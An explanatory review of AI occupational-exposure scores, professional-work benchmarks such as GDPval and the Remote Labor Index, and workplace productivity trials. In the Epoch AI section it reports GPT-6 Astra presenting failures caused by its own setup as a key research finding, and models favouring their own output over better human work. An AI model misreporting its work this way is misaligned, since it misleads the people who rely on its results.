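Exposure scores are fairly good at separating physical tasks from non-physical ones. Mouchel and colleagues tested this against a classification of O*NET tasks that Microsoft researchers had made with GPT-5 and checked against human judgments. In a random pair of one physical and one non-physical task, the 2023 benchmark ranks the non-physical task as more exposed 81.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The new versions do so 86.6% to 91.5% of the time.

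Two details make the improvement less impressive. The best result came from the simplest version, with no context and equal weights. Averaging seven ratings also produces finer scores than the benchmark's 0, 0.5 and 1, which helps to break ties. When the researchers rounded the new scores to the same three values, the calibrated version with context fell to 76.7%, below the benchmark.

The scores are much less reliable among tasks that are not physical. The ratings in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* have a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with β across all tasks, but only 0.38 to 0.43 once physical tasks are left out. Much of the agreement between the two measures thus comes from both giving physical tasks low scores. Mouchel and colleagues also found that the benchmark's scores were barely better than chance among tasks it scored at 0.5 or higher. They ranked a task that people use Claude for above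 one they don't 54% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the new versions.

Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that GPT-4's scores and those of Felten, Raj and Seamans mostly measure how much of a job is mental work. Rai says Webb's patent scores avoid this problem. If Rai is right, a high score on either of the first two measures mainly shows that people do the job at a desk, which O*NET could have shown without any ratings of AI. Such a score would help little in deciding which parts of an accountant's or a lawyer's work are still beyond AI, where the answer is least obvious.

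### "Not exposed" does not mean beyond AI

A task can be rated E0 for several reasons, and only some of them have to do with the limits of AI, so E0 is not simply a list of work that AI cannot do. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), which adapts the 2023 rubric to a survey of British workers, labels its lowest class "AI-resilient", which can suggest that it is such a list.

A task can be rated E0 even if AI could do a large part of it, as long as that part is less than half. Suppose a chemistry lecturer spends 50 minutes preparing a class and 70 minutes teaching it. If AI did all the preparation perfectly, the lecturer would save 42% of the time and the task would still be E0. O*NET lists preparing and delivering chemistry lectures as a single task. The calibrated index scores it zero, although people use Claude for it.

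A task may also score zero because older technology already does it. One of O*NET's tasks for telephone operators is to watch the signal lights on a switchboard and press buttons to make connections. Automatic exchanges have connected calls for about a century, so a language model saves no time on this task, and it scores zero. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating such tasks, and gave making reservations as an example.

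The rubric can also rate a task E0 regardless of what machines can do. It assumes an AI without a body, so mainly physical tasks are E0 by definition. A robot that welded car frames perfectly would not change the rating for welding. The rubric treats in-person contact similarly, so flight attendants' announcements of delays and descents score zero even though a synthetic voice could read them out.

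The calibration sample includes 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use. The calibrated index rates 304 of them (24%) as E0, and the uncalibrated version with context rates 159 (12%) that way. Many of the tasks rated E0 involve some drafting or record-keeping, but most of the time goes to other work. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that a low score means only that the AI described in the rubric cannot halve the time a task takes. They call the zeros the least reliable part of the calibrated index.

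Some E0 tasks are surely beyond current AI. The 2023 rubric's example of E0 is an inspector adjusting, cleaning or repairing faulty equipment, which a chatbot clearly cannot do. But E0 also includes the switchboard and the chemistry lecture, and the label does not distinguish them from the repair work. Ratings from 2023 also describe the models available that year.

### "Exposed" does not mean AI can do it alone

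An exposed task can still remain beyond current AI. Under the halved-time test, a person may still do up to half of the original work, including the decision that matters most. For example, Eloundou and colleagues put allergists prescribing medication in E2. They explain that the model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions, but a person still has to use judgment to make the final decision.

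Mathematicians are a more extreme case. GPT-4 rated all of their tasks E1, the highest score, though no chatbot could then do a mathematician's research alone. Eloundou and colleagues warn, below their list of the most exposed occupations, that large time savings do not necessarily mean AI can fully automate the tasks.

When the researchers checked their own labels, they found that the 50% threshold corresponded closely to whether the AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. An E1 rating may therefore be a reasonable first guess at where AI comes close to working alone. But they judged this from reading the tasks and did not have AI attempt any of them. Even when AI can do nearly all of a task, someone may still have to finish the rest, and checking an AI's proof or prescription may take more skill than writing the first draft.

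### What exposure scores are for

Defenders of exposure scores can fairly reply that much of this criticism concerns a purpose the scores never had. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, and deliberately did not separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. They wanted to know whether language models might affect a large part of the economy, and a rough rating of every task in the country suits that question better than a careful test of fifty tasks.

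Exposure scores can also identify possible changes to work before people adopt AI. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argue that usage records can severely understate what AI can do in sectors where organisations are slow to adopt it. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* defends the estimates as necessary for studying AI's effects on the labour market, but warns against treating them as foregone conclusions.

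There is some evidence that exposure scores can help predict unemployment risk. Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro (2025), cited by Lund and colleagues, found that no single score predicted it well. A weighted combination of several scores did much better, explaining 29.8% of the differences between occupations. That is useful for deciding which occupations to examine, though a link with unemployment does not show that AI caused it.

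The defence is convincing for E1 and E2 as guides to where AI may matter, but it does not support using E0 as a list of what AI cannot do. For that, raters would have to record why a task is E0: because it needs hands, because the law requires or the customer wants a person present, because another machine already does it, or because AI was tried on it and failed. Mouchel and colleagues' models wrote a paragraph of reasoning for every rating. One, for instance, rated a neuropsychologist's counselling of families as E0 because it requires in-person presence and real-time interaction. The researchers stored all of this output, so sorting the E0 tasks by reason would not require new ratings. It could not show which tasks AI had failed at, though, because the models rated only descriptions of the work.

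## Tests of AI on professional work

Researchers can only find out whether AI fails at a task by having it attempt the task. These trials measure demonstrated performance, and since 2025 they have covered price quotes, corporate law questions, engagement rings and bathroom designs. The best scores published in 2026 range from 3% on one test to more than 70% on others. Much of this variation comes from how researchers built the tests.

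### Five decisions behind a score

To test AI on the billing complaints that customer service representatives settle, a tester first has to choose the cases. These might be double charges with a clear record, or complaints from customers who have lost the receipt and misremember the month. The tester also has to decide which materials to provide, because the task is easier if the AI receives the one relevant page of the account than if it has to find that page in a billing system. The answers then need a standard to meet. "Contains no errors", "a supervisor would send it unchanged" and "as good as a representative's reply" could give three different scores for the same 200 answers. Finally, a person or an AI model has to judge whether each answer meets the standard.

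The last decision is how to compare the AI with people. An AI that satisfies the supervisor in 90% of cases is close to the level of experienced representatives if they manage 92%, but well below it if they manage 99%.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, named after gross domestic product, draws directly on O*NET. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. From each sector they took the digital occupations with the highest total pay, usually five. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

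GDPval can include an occupation even if 40% of its weighted tasks are done away from a computer. It tests only computer work, so an AI could get a perfect score for an occupation with 40% of the listed work untested.

People from the 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, then wrote test tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished deliverable. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote. The files include a price list, but the worker has to look up the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and each takes a professional seven hours on average.

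The experts matched their requests to O*NET task statements so that the set would cover each occupation broadly. But the published scores come from a subset of 220 requests, only five per occupation, and O*NET lists about 20 tasks for a typical occupation. Most task statements therefore probably have no matching request in the subset, and hardly any can have several.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose test tasks by O*NET category or share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few fields that can earn a high return on the best models. Their test covers eleven such fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. This selection makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but finding the tasks that remain beyond AI also requires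 testing fields that are less lucrative markets for it, such as insurance.

GDPval's graders are other experts from the same occupation, who see the request and rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. One comparison takes over an hour. In the launch study, each model did every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from an AI, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

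The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the AI's work. Most reports add ties to this figure, where the expert finds the two equally good. An AI whose work was as good as the professionals' would win as often as it lost, so parity is 50% if there are no ties. If 14% of comparisons are ties, parity is 57% (43% wins plus 14% ties).

When the test launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, so expert graders still preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time. Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Graders preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's.

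Graders chose the better of two deliverables, so the 74% figure is not the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 Pro could do without correction. The better deliverable may still contain a mistake that would make a manager send it back, and the worse one may be usable. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work and tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. In practice, O*NET's complaint task involves a customer's account, the company's billing system and a conversation, any one of which would disqualify it. The requests also give the full context, and the models did worse when the researchers supplied less of it.

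### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that clients bought. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected finished projects from freelancers on Upwork. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the collection has 240 projects in 23 fields, with more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. For one of the longest, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The projects lean towards design, video and audio because judges have to be able to assess the results by looking or listening.

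An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Human judges (three per project in the original study) then compare the result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good.

The Center for AI Safety also describes this standard as quality that a paying client would accept, but the two are not quite the same. Clients paid about $600 per project on average. A client who could get a similar result for $50 might accept a plainer ring than the one a professional jeweller modelled. The automation rate may therefore understate how much AI work such clients would accept, though the standard is sensible for work that has to compete on quality.

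In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8%). Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 20 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 15.

Some reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1% instead of 15.8%. The difference is probably due to an interruption. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls stopped the run after 218 projects. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes in those 218 projects, while 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes in the full 240, so the Center seems to have completed the run afterwards.

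Better tools account for some of the rise since 2025. Brand and Burnham report that in the first round, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, the agents had 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second AI agent checked each result against the brief and sent it back for revision.

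The older models were tested with older set-ups, so it is unclear how much of the rise from six projects to 38 is due to the models themselves. But tools alone did little for Claude Opus 4.5, which reached only 4% despite having a much longer time limit and more software than the first agents.

The results often look right at first glance. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone. Fable 5 modelled a far better ring than earlier AI systems had, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's results in detail and considers none of them acceptable as finished work.

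The fake bathroom also shows why the choice of judge matters. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models, but it passed far too many projects from newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. To catch a fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes, and AI agents are weak at operating such programs. The AI judge still ranked the models roughly correctly, so it can help track progress but not decide which tasks AI has completed.

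### Why one test gives 74% and another 4%

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third test, APEX-Agents. It comes from the recruiting company Mercor and covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In February 2026 the three tests looked like this:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
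| Origin | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for AI | Past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers | Images, video, 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts, comparing with a person's work | An AI model, checking a list of facts | People, comparing with a freelancer's work |
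| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use nearly the same standard, counting an AI's work as a success if it is at least as good as a person's, so the standard probably doesn't explain the low freelance scores. The Center for AI Safety found in July that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, although Brand and Burnham offered length as one reason for the low scores.

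The other reason given, the kind of output, is more convincing. AI models handle text better than images and sound. Most GDPval tasks require office documents, which a model can produce by writing text and code. Many freelance projects need design software that an agent must operate by looking at the screen and clicking, and every flaw in the result is visible. Scores of 74% on office documents and 4% on video and 3D design can both be right, but neither score, nor their average, measures the share of all computer work that AI can do.

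APEX-Agents scores have since risen quickly. By late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%. Mercor has revised the test since launching it, so part of the increase from 30% may come from the revision.

### Tasks that arrive ready to do

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on these tests would not show that AI can automate whole jobs. In all three, the AI receives one set of instructions and hands in one set of results. At work, people often have to find out what the client or manager wants, ask again when the answer is unclear, and revise after criticism. They also have to follow company policies and know what colleagues are already doing. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI gets only the files the task needs. APEX-Agents adds duplicates and unrelated projects to search through, but Brand and Burnham can't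 tell how closely this resembles the clutter in a real company's files.

They expect high scores to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. This forecast rests on an analogy, though GDPval's experiment with less context supports the idea behind it. The argument applies least to the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers often do start with a brief and a folder of files. An AI that delivered the earbud animations to a professional standard would have done nearly all of that job, apart from winning the client and handling any later changes.

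GDPval also gets easier over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of its tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task calls for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an AI with web access can now look up what happened.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested AI on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a first attempt, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks and they failed every one. He proposed that people in other jobs do the same and repeat the exercise as models improve.

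The organisation expanded the idea in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six AI models attempted 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research project planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

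This is closer to ordinary office work than GDPval is, because the model has to find and use the relevant context itself. But the sample is very small and comes from one employer, which set its own standard.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65%, meaning that their work met 65% of the requirements on the grading lists. But Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easy ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

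In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It capped their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style to learn from, while the human designer had made a simple one. A reader of the article saw a resemblance to the early Remote Labor Index results. According to the reader, 45.6% of failures in those results were work below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed deliverables.

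A model can score much higher when a test counts requirements met than when it counts tasks finished. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a set of 91 tasks called AA-Briefcase from long projects with thousands of scattered messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on just 3% of the tasks. Occasional failures are enough to produce such a gap. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. The share of requirements met may matter to someone who wants help with a draft, but the share of tasks finished is the relevant figure for automation, unless some of the requirements are merely desirable.

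In November 2026 Epoch AI published a new round of tests on newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work and graded the results by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Leading such an index therefore does not show that a model can do a particular employer's work unaided.

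In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes the other weaknesses harder to fix, because a model that can't tell when a person's report is better has little to guide its revisions.

When two Claude models analysed a data centre, their work met the standard Epoch AI expects of a contractor but fell short of what it expects from its staff. Whether that task remains beyond AI therefore depends on which of the two the AI would replace.

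No model passed any task, but before the October round Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the pass rate can stay at zero indefinitely while AI takes over more of the work. To avoid this, testers need to keep the removed tasks in the record as successes.

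### What a failed test proves

A failed test shows that a particular model did not meet the standard with the tools, instructions and budget it was given. Some failures disappear after a small change to those conditions. GPT-5 put stray black squares into more than half of the PDF files it made for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave it general instructions to check its work thoroughly, including by converting each file to an image and inspecting it. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

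Brand and Burnham suspect that weak set-ups lowered other scores too. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux desktop that some Remote Labor Index agents used, so those agents had to use less capable programs. APEX-Agents offered 79 tools, many of which merely repackaged software that the models could probably already use directly.

A better prompt can also contain part of the work. The GDPval instructions were the same for every task, so they included no work specific to any one task. But suppose a researcher saw GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment and told it to raise the output limit and discard the empty answers. The second attempt might well succeed, but the researcher would have supplied the judgment missing from the first. The task would still count as beyond current AI, because a person had to correct the result.

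Extra attempts raise a similar difficulty, because an AI that produces one acceptable report in four tries has not automated the report if a person must read all four to find it. Patwardhan and colleagues tried having GPT-5 choose the best of four versions, which would remove the need for a person to do so. This works only if the AI can reliably recognise good work. There is reason to doubt that it can, since the AI judge of freelance projects was too generous and the models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output.

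A success is usually stronger evidence than a failure, because it shows that AI can do at least that case, while a failure may be due to the test's set-up. Failures are more convincing when several models with good tools fail for the same reason. Epoch AI's research tasks come fairly close to this. The models had what a new employee would have, but they struggled to choose what to investigate and to interpret the results, which different software would not fix. The crude prongs on Fable 5's ring are weaker evidence, because better software or more practice with it might be enough to improve them.

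Results also go out of date within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after the July round of the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents need the same skill to use design software, so in a new round they might well complete some of the 202 projects that Fable 5 failed.

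## Field experiments in workplaces

In the tests described so far, an AI attempts a task alone and somebody grades the result. In a field experiment, people get an AI system for their real work, and researchers compare their output with that of similar people who don't have it. Researchers usually assign the AI at random, so that the faster or keener workers don't all end up in one group. The difference in output reflects everything people do with the AI, including writing the request, waiting, reading the answer, correcting it, and sometimes throwing it away and starting over. Test scores leave these steps out, and raters who only imagine the task can forget them.

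### From cases per hour to minutes per case

The first large result came from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support staff at a large company that introduced an AI assistant to some of them earlier than to others. The assistant suggested replies, which staff could ignore. Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled gained about 30%, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. The assistant used a version of GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, so the 15% gain is no guide to what a current system would add.

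Exposure ratings concern time, so a gain in output needs converting before anyone can compare the two. If output per hour rises by a fraction g, then

time saved per case = 1 − 1 / (1 + g) = g / (1 + g)

A 15% gain in cases settled per hour (g = 0.15) cuts the time per case by 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%. Someone who used to settle four cases an hour, at 15 minutes each, now settles 4.6, at about 13 minutes each. Even the 30% gain among the least skilled staff cuts the time per case by only 23%. To pass the halved-time test that most exposure scores use, staff would have to settle twice as many cases an hour.

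Raters could still be right to call the work exposed despite a time saving of only 13%, because a rating applies to one task, while the 15% gain is an average over everything support staff do in an hour. If AI halved the time for 26% of their work and did nothing for the rest, the average saving would also be 13%. But a reader who takes an occupation's "exposed" label to mean that staff get through twice as much work would greatly overestimate the gain.

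The average effect also depends on how many people use the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024. Half of the 7,137 workers got Copilot, an AI assistant inside their email, meeting and document programs. Before the trial, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, or 11%. People who used it in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. Time in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change their email habits alone but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The researchers had records of clicks and times but not of content, so the trial can't show whether the emails got better or worse.

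### The cost of checking

Whether AI saves time on a task depends heavily on how long it takes to check the result. Say a task takes T minutes by hand. Writing the request and waiting take r minutes, checking the result takes c, and the worker can use the result with probability a. Otherwise the worker does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is

r + c + (1 − a) × T

so AI saves time only if r + c is less than a × T. Take a 60-minute task with r = 5. If checking takes 10 minutes and 70% of the results are usable, the task takes 33 minutes on average, a saving of 45%. If checking takes 30 minutes and 40% are usable, it takes 71 minutes, which is longer than doing it by hand. When fewer than half of the results are usable, AI can't halve the time however quick the checking is. (Workers often repair a bad result instead of starting again, which makes the real arithmetic kinder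 than this.)

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks from projects they had contributed to for five years on average. It randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which mostly meant a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers were free to ignore the AI when it was available, so part of the slowdown must have come from using it where it didn't help.

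Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better, which fits the formula, since an expert's T is short while c may be no shorter than anyone else's. Becker and colleagues warn that 16 developers are too few to attribute the slowdown to any one cause.

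The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also overestimated AI's benefits on 24 very simple tasks. AI made them faster on six, including summarising a paragraph, and slower on five, including naming the colour that results from mixing white and black. It reduced their mental effort on 17 of the tasks, and people may mistake less effort for less time. These errors matter for exposure scores, because raters make the same kind of guess about time without doing the task.

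Workers can also save time by not checking AI output enough, which leaves errors in their work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave realistic exercises to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short course in using it. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and took 25.1% less time. Graders scored their work at 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI.

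The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They got a spreadsheet that looked complete, along with notes from interviews with insiders. The notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had tested versions of this exercise until they found one that GPT-4 reliably struggled with.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and short course |
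|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Graders' score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI finished sooner and wrote more coherent recommendations, but were wrong more often. If the study had measured only speed and coherence, the result would have looked like a success. The gap between the two AI groups could be chance, since each had only about 120 people. A 2026 model might well interpret the interviews correctly, so the exercise doesn't belong on a list of tasks that remain beyond AI. The more lasting finding is that highly trained people, working in their own field, passed on an AI's wrong answer that many of them would probably have avoided without it.

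### Developers who won't work without AI

The 19% slowdown is also out of date. METR (2026) started a new round in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who brought more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks they are probably too low. More and more developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. The lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably also discouraged them. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. By that estimate, AI would cut the time by 90%, far more than the halved-time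 test requires, but those tasks were left out of the experiment. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and then had trouble saying how long either job had taken.

TFD (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' expectations therefore had some predictive value, but even on these tasks AI came nowhere near halving the time. The estimates can't correct for the tasks that developers withheld from the experiment, which are the ones where AI is most likely to have halved the time.

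METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning developers rather than individual tasks to the AI or no-AI condition. Trials in other occupations will probably also struggle to find people willing to work without AI, because such people become scarcer as AI gets better at the work. The tasks that AI has just learned to do alone are therefore among the first to drop out of the experiments.

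### An AI agent that answers customers itself

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which AI did the work under a person's supervision, whereas in most of these trials AI helped a person do the work. In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba gave an AI agent to 302 of 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao. The agent conducted chats about standard problems from start to finish, while the worker watched and took over if necessary. Chats of this type made up only 5.8% of the 680,676 in the data, and workers handled the rest themselves.

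The agent took on 11,069 chats. The researchers compared each with a similar chat that a person in the other group had handled alone:

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Software called in the worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change |
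| Software called in the worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |

When the agent failed, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. Customers in the frustrated group were also six percentage points more likely to return within a week. Workers put less effort into those chats, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought they had already lost the customer. Counting both successes and failures, standard chats were 16.8% shorter for workers who had the agent, and all chats were 3.2% shorter.

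These figures come closer than the others to showing which work AI can complete. The agent finished about a third of the standard chats without a person taking over, or only about 2% of all chats. Customers came back about as often after these chats as after chats with a person, so the agent seems to have solved problems about as often. But customers rated it much lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its manner. AI could therefore already do this work in 2024 if the standard is solving the customer's problem, but not if customers must also be as satisfied as they are with a person.

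The breakdown in the table is weaker evidence than the overall result. Workers were randomly assigned to the two groups, but chats were not randomly assigned to the table's four rows, and the chats that the agent finished were probably easy. The researchers matched chats on twelve recorded characteristics, but these may not capture how muddled a customer's story was. Chat length also doesn't measure how much time the worker spent. People in this job handle about three chats at once, so a chat that the agent finishes may take almost none of the worker's attention.

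Some of the benefit appeared in chats that workers still handled without the AI. These became 1.8% shorter and got slightly better ratings, apparently because workers switched away from them less. An exposure score does not capture this kind of effect because it rates each task separately.

### Do exposure scores predict the gains?

Put side by side as changes in time, the results look like this:

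| Work | AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming exercise | GitHub Copilot (2023 study) | −56% |
| Office email, regular users | Microsoft Copilot, 2023–24 | −31% |
| Consultants' 18 shoe tasks | GPT-4, 2023 | −25% |
| Developers' own tasks, returning participants | late 2025 tools | −18% |
| Standard chats at Alibaba | AI agent, 2024 | −17% |
| Customer support | GPT-3-based assistant | −13% |
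| Developers' own tasks, new participants | late 2025 tools | −4% |
| Developers' own tasks, first round | early 2025 tools | +19% |

Only the programming exercise passes the halved-time test. Becker and colleagues, who cite it, note that participants had to write a very basic web server and could see the automatic checks their code had to pass. The exercise is closer to the self-contained task that a rater pictures than to a developer's ordinary work.

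A proper test of exposure scores would need experiments that measure AI's gains on many tasks with different ratings, including tasks rated unexposed. The existing experiments can't provide that test because they cluster in support, programming, writing and consulting, which are all highly exposed. The closest substitute is survey evidence. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that workers in more exposed occupations say AI saves them more time, but the savings are small, at 2.8% of working hours for professional users and 1.9% for administrative ones. These are also the workers' own estimates, and the developers in METR's experiment were wrong even about whether AI saved them time. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that exposure scores account for 7% to 44% of the variation in adoption between tasks, though adoption doesn't measure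 time saved.

The gains also vary a lot within one kind of work, which is a further reason to doubt that a score could predict them well. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 16 estimates for programming. The average gain is 0.33 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but almost all of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

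The effect of AI on a task depends greatly on who does the work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) covers another trial at Alibaba, in which customer service workers had help from AI. The weakest fifth responded about 12% faster with it, while the best fifth became 9% slower and their customers were more likely to return within ten minutes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes a similar pattern among doctors, where AI note-taking mainly saves time for those who were slow at their notes. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found larger gains for less educated people when 1,174 adults worked on a business problem online. The exposure rubric rates a task for a worker of average skill, and that single rating can't be right for both the weakest and the best workers when AI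 speeds up the former and slows down the latter.

### Helping with a task and finishing it alone

A productivity gain in an experiment doesn't show that the task is no longer beyond AI. The 15% gain in customer support could have arisen if AI had cut the time spent on every case by 13%, or if it had resolved 13% of cases by itself and not helped with the rest. AI would have completed cases only in the second scenario. Staff kept control of every reply, so something like the first happened.

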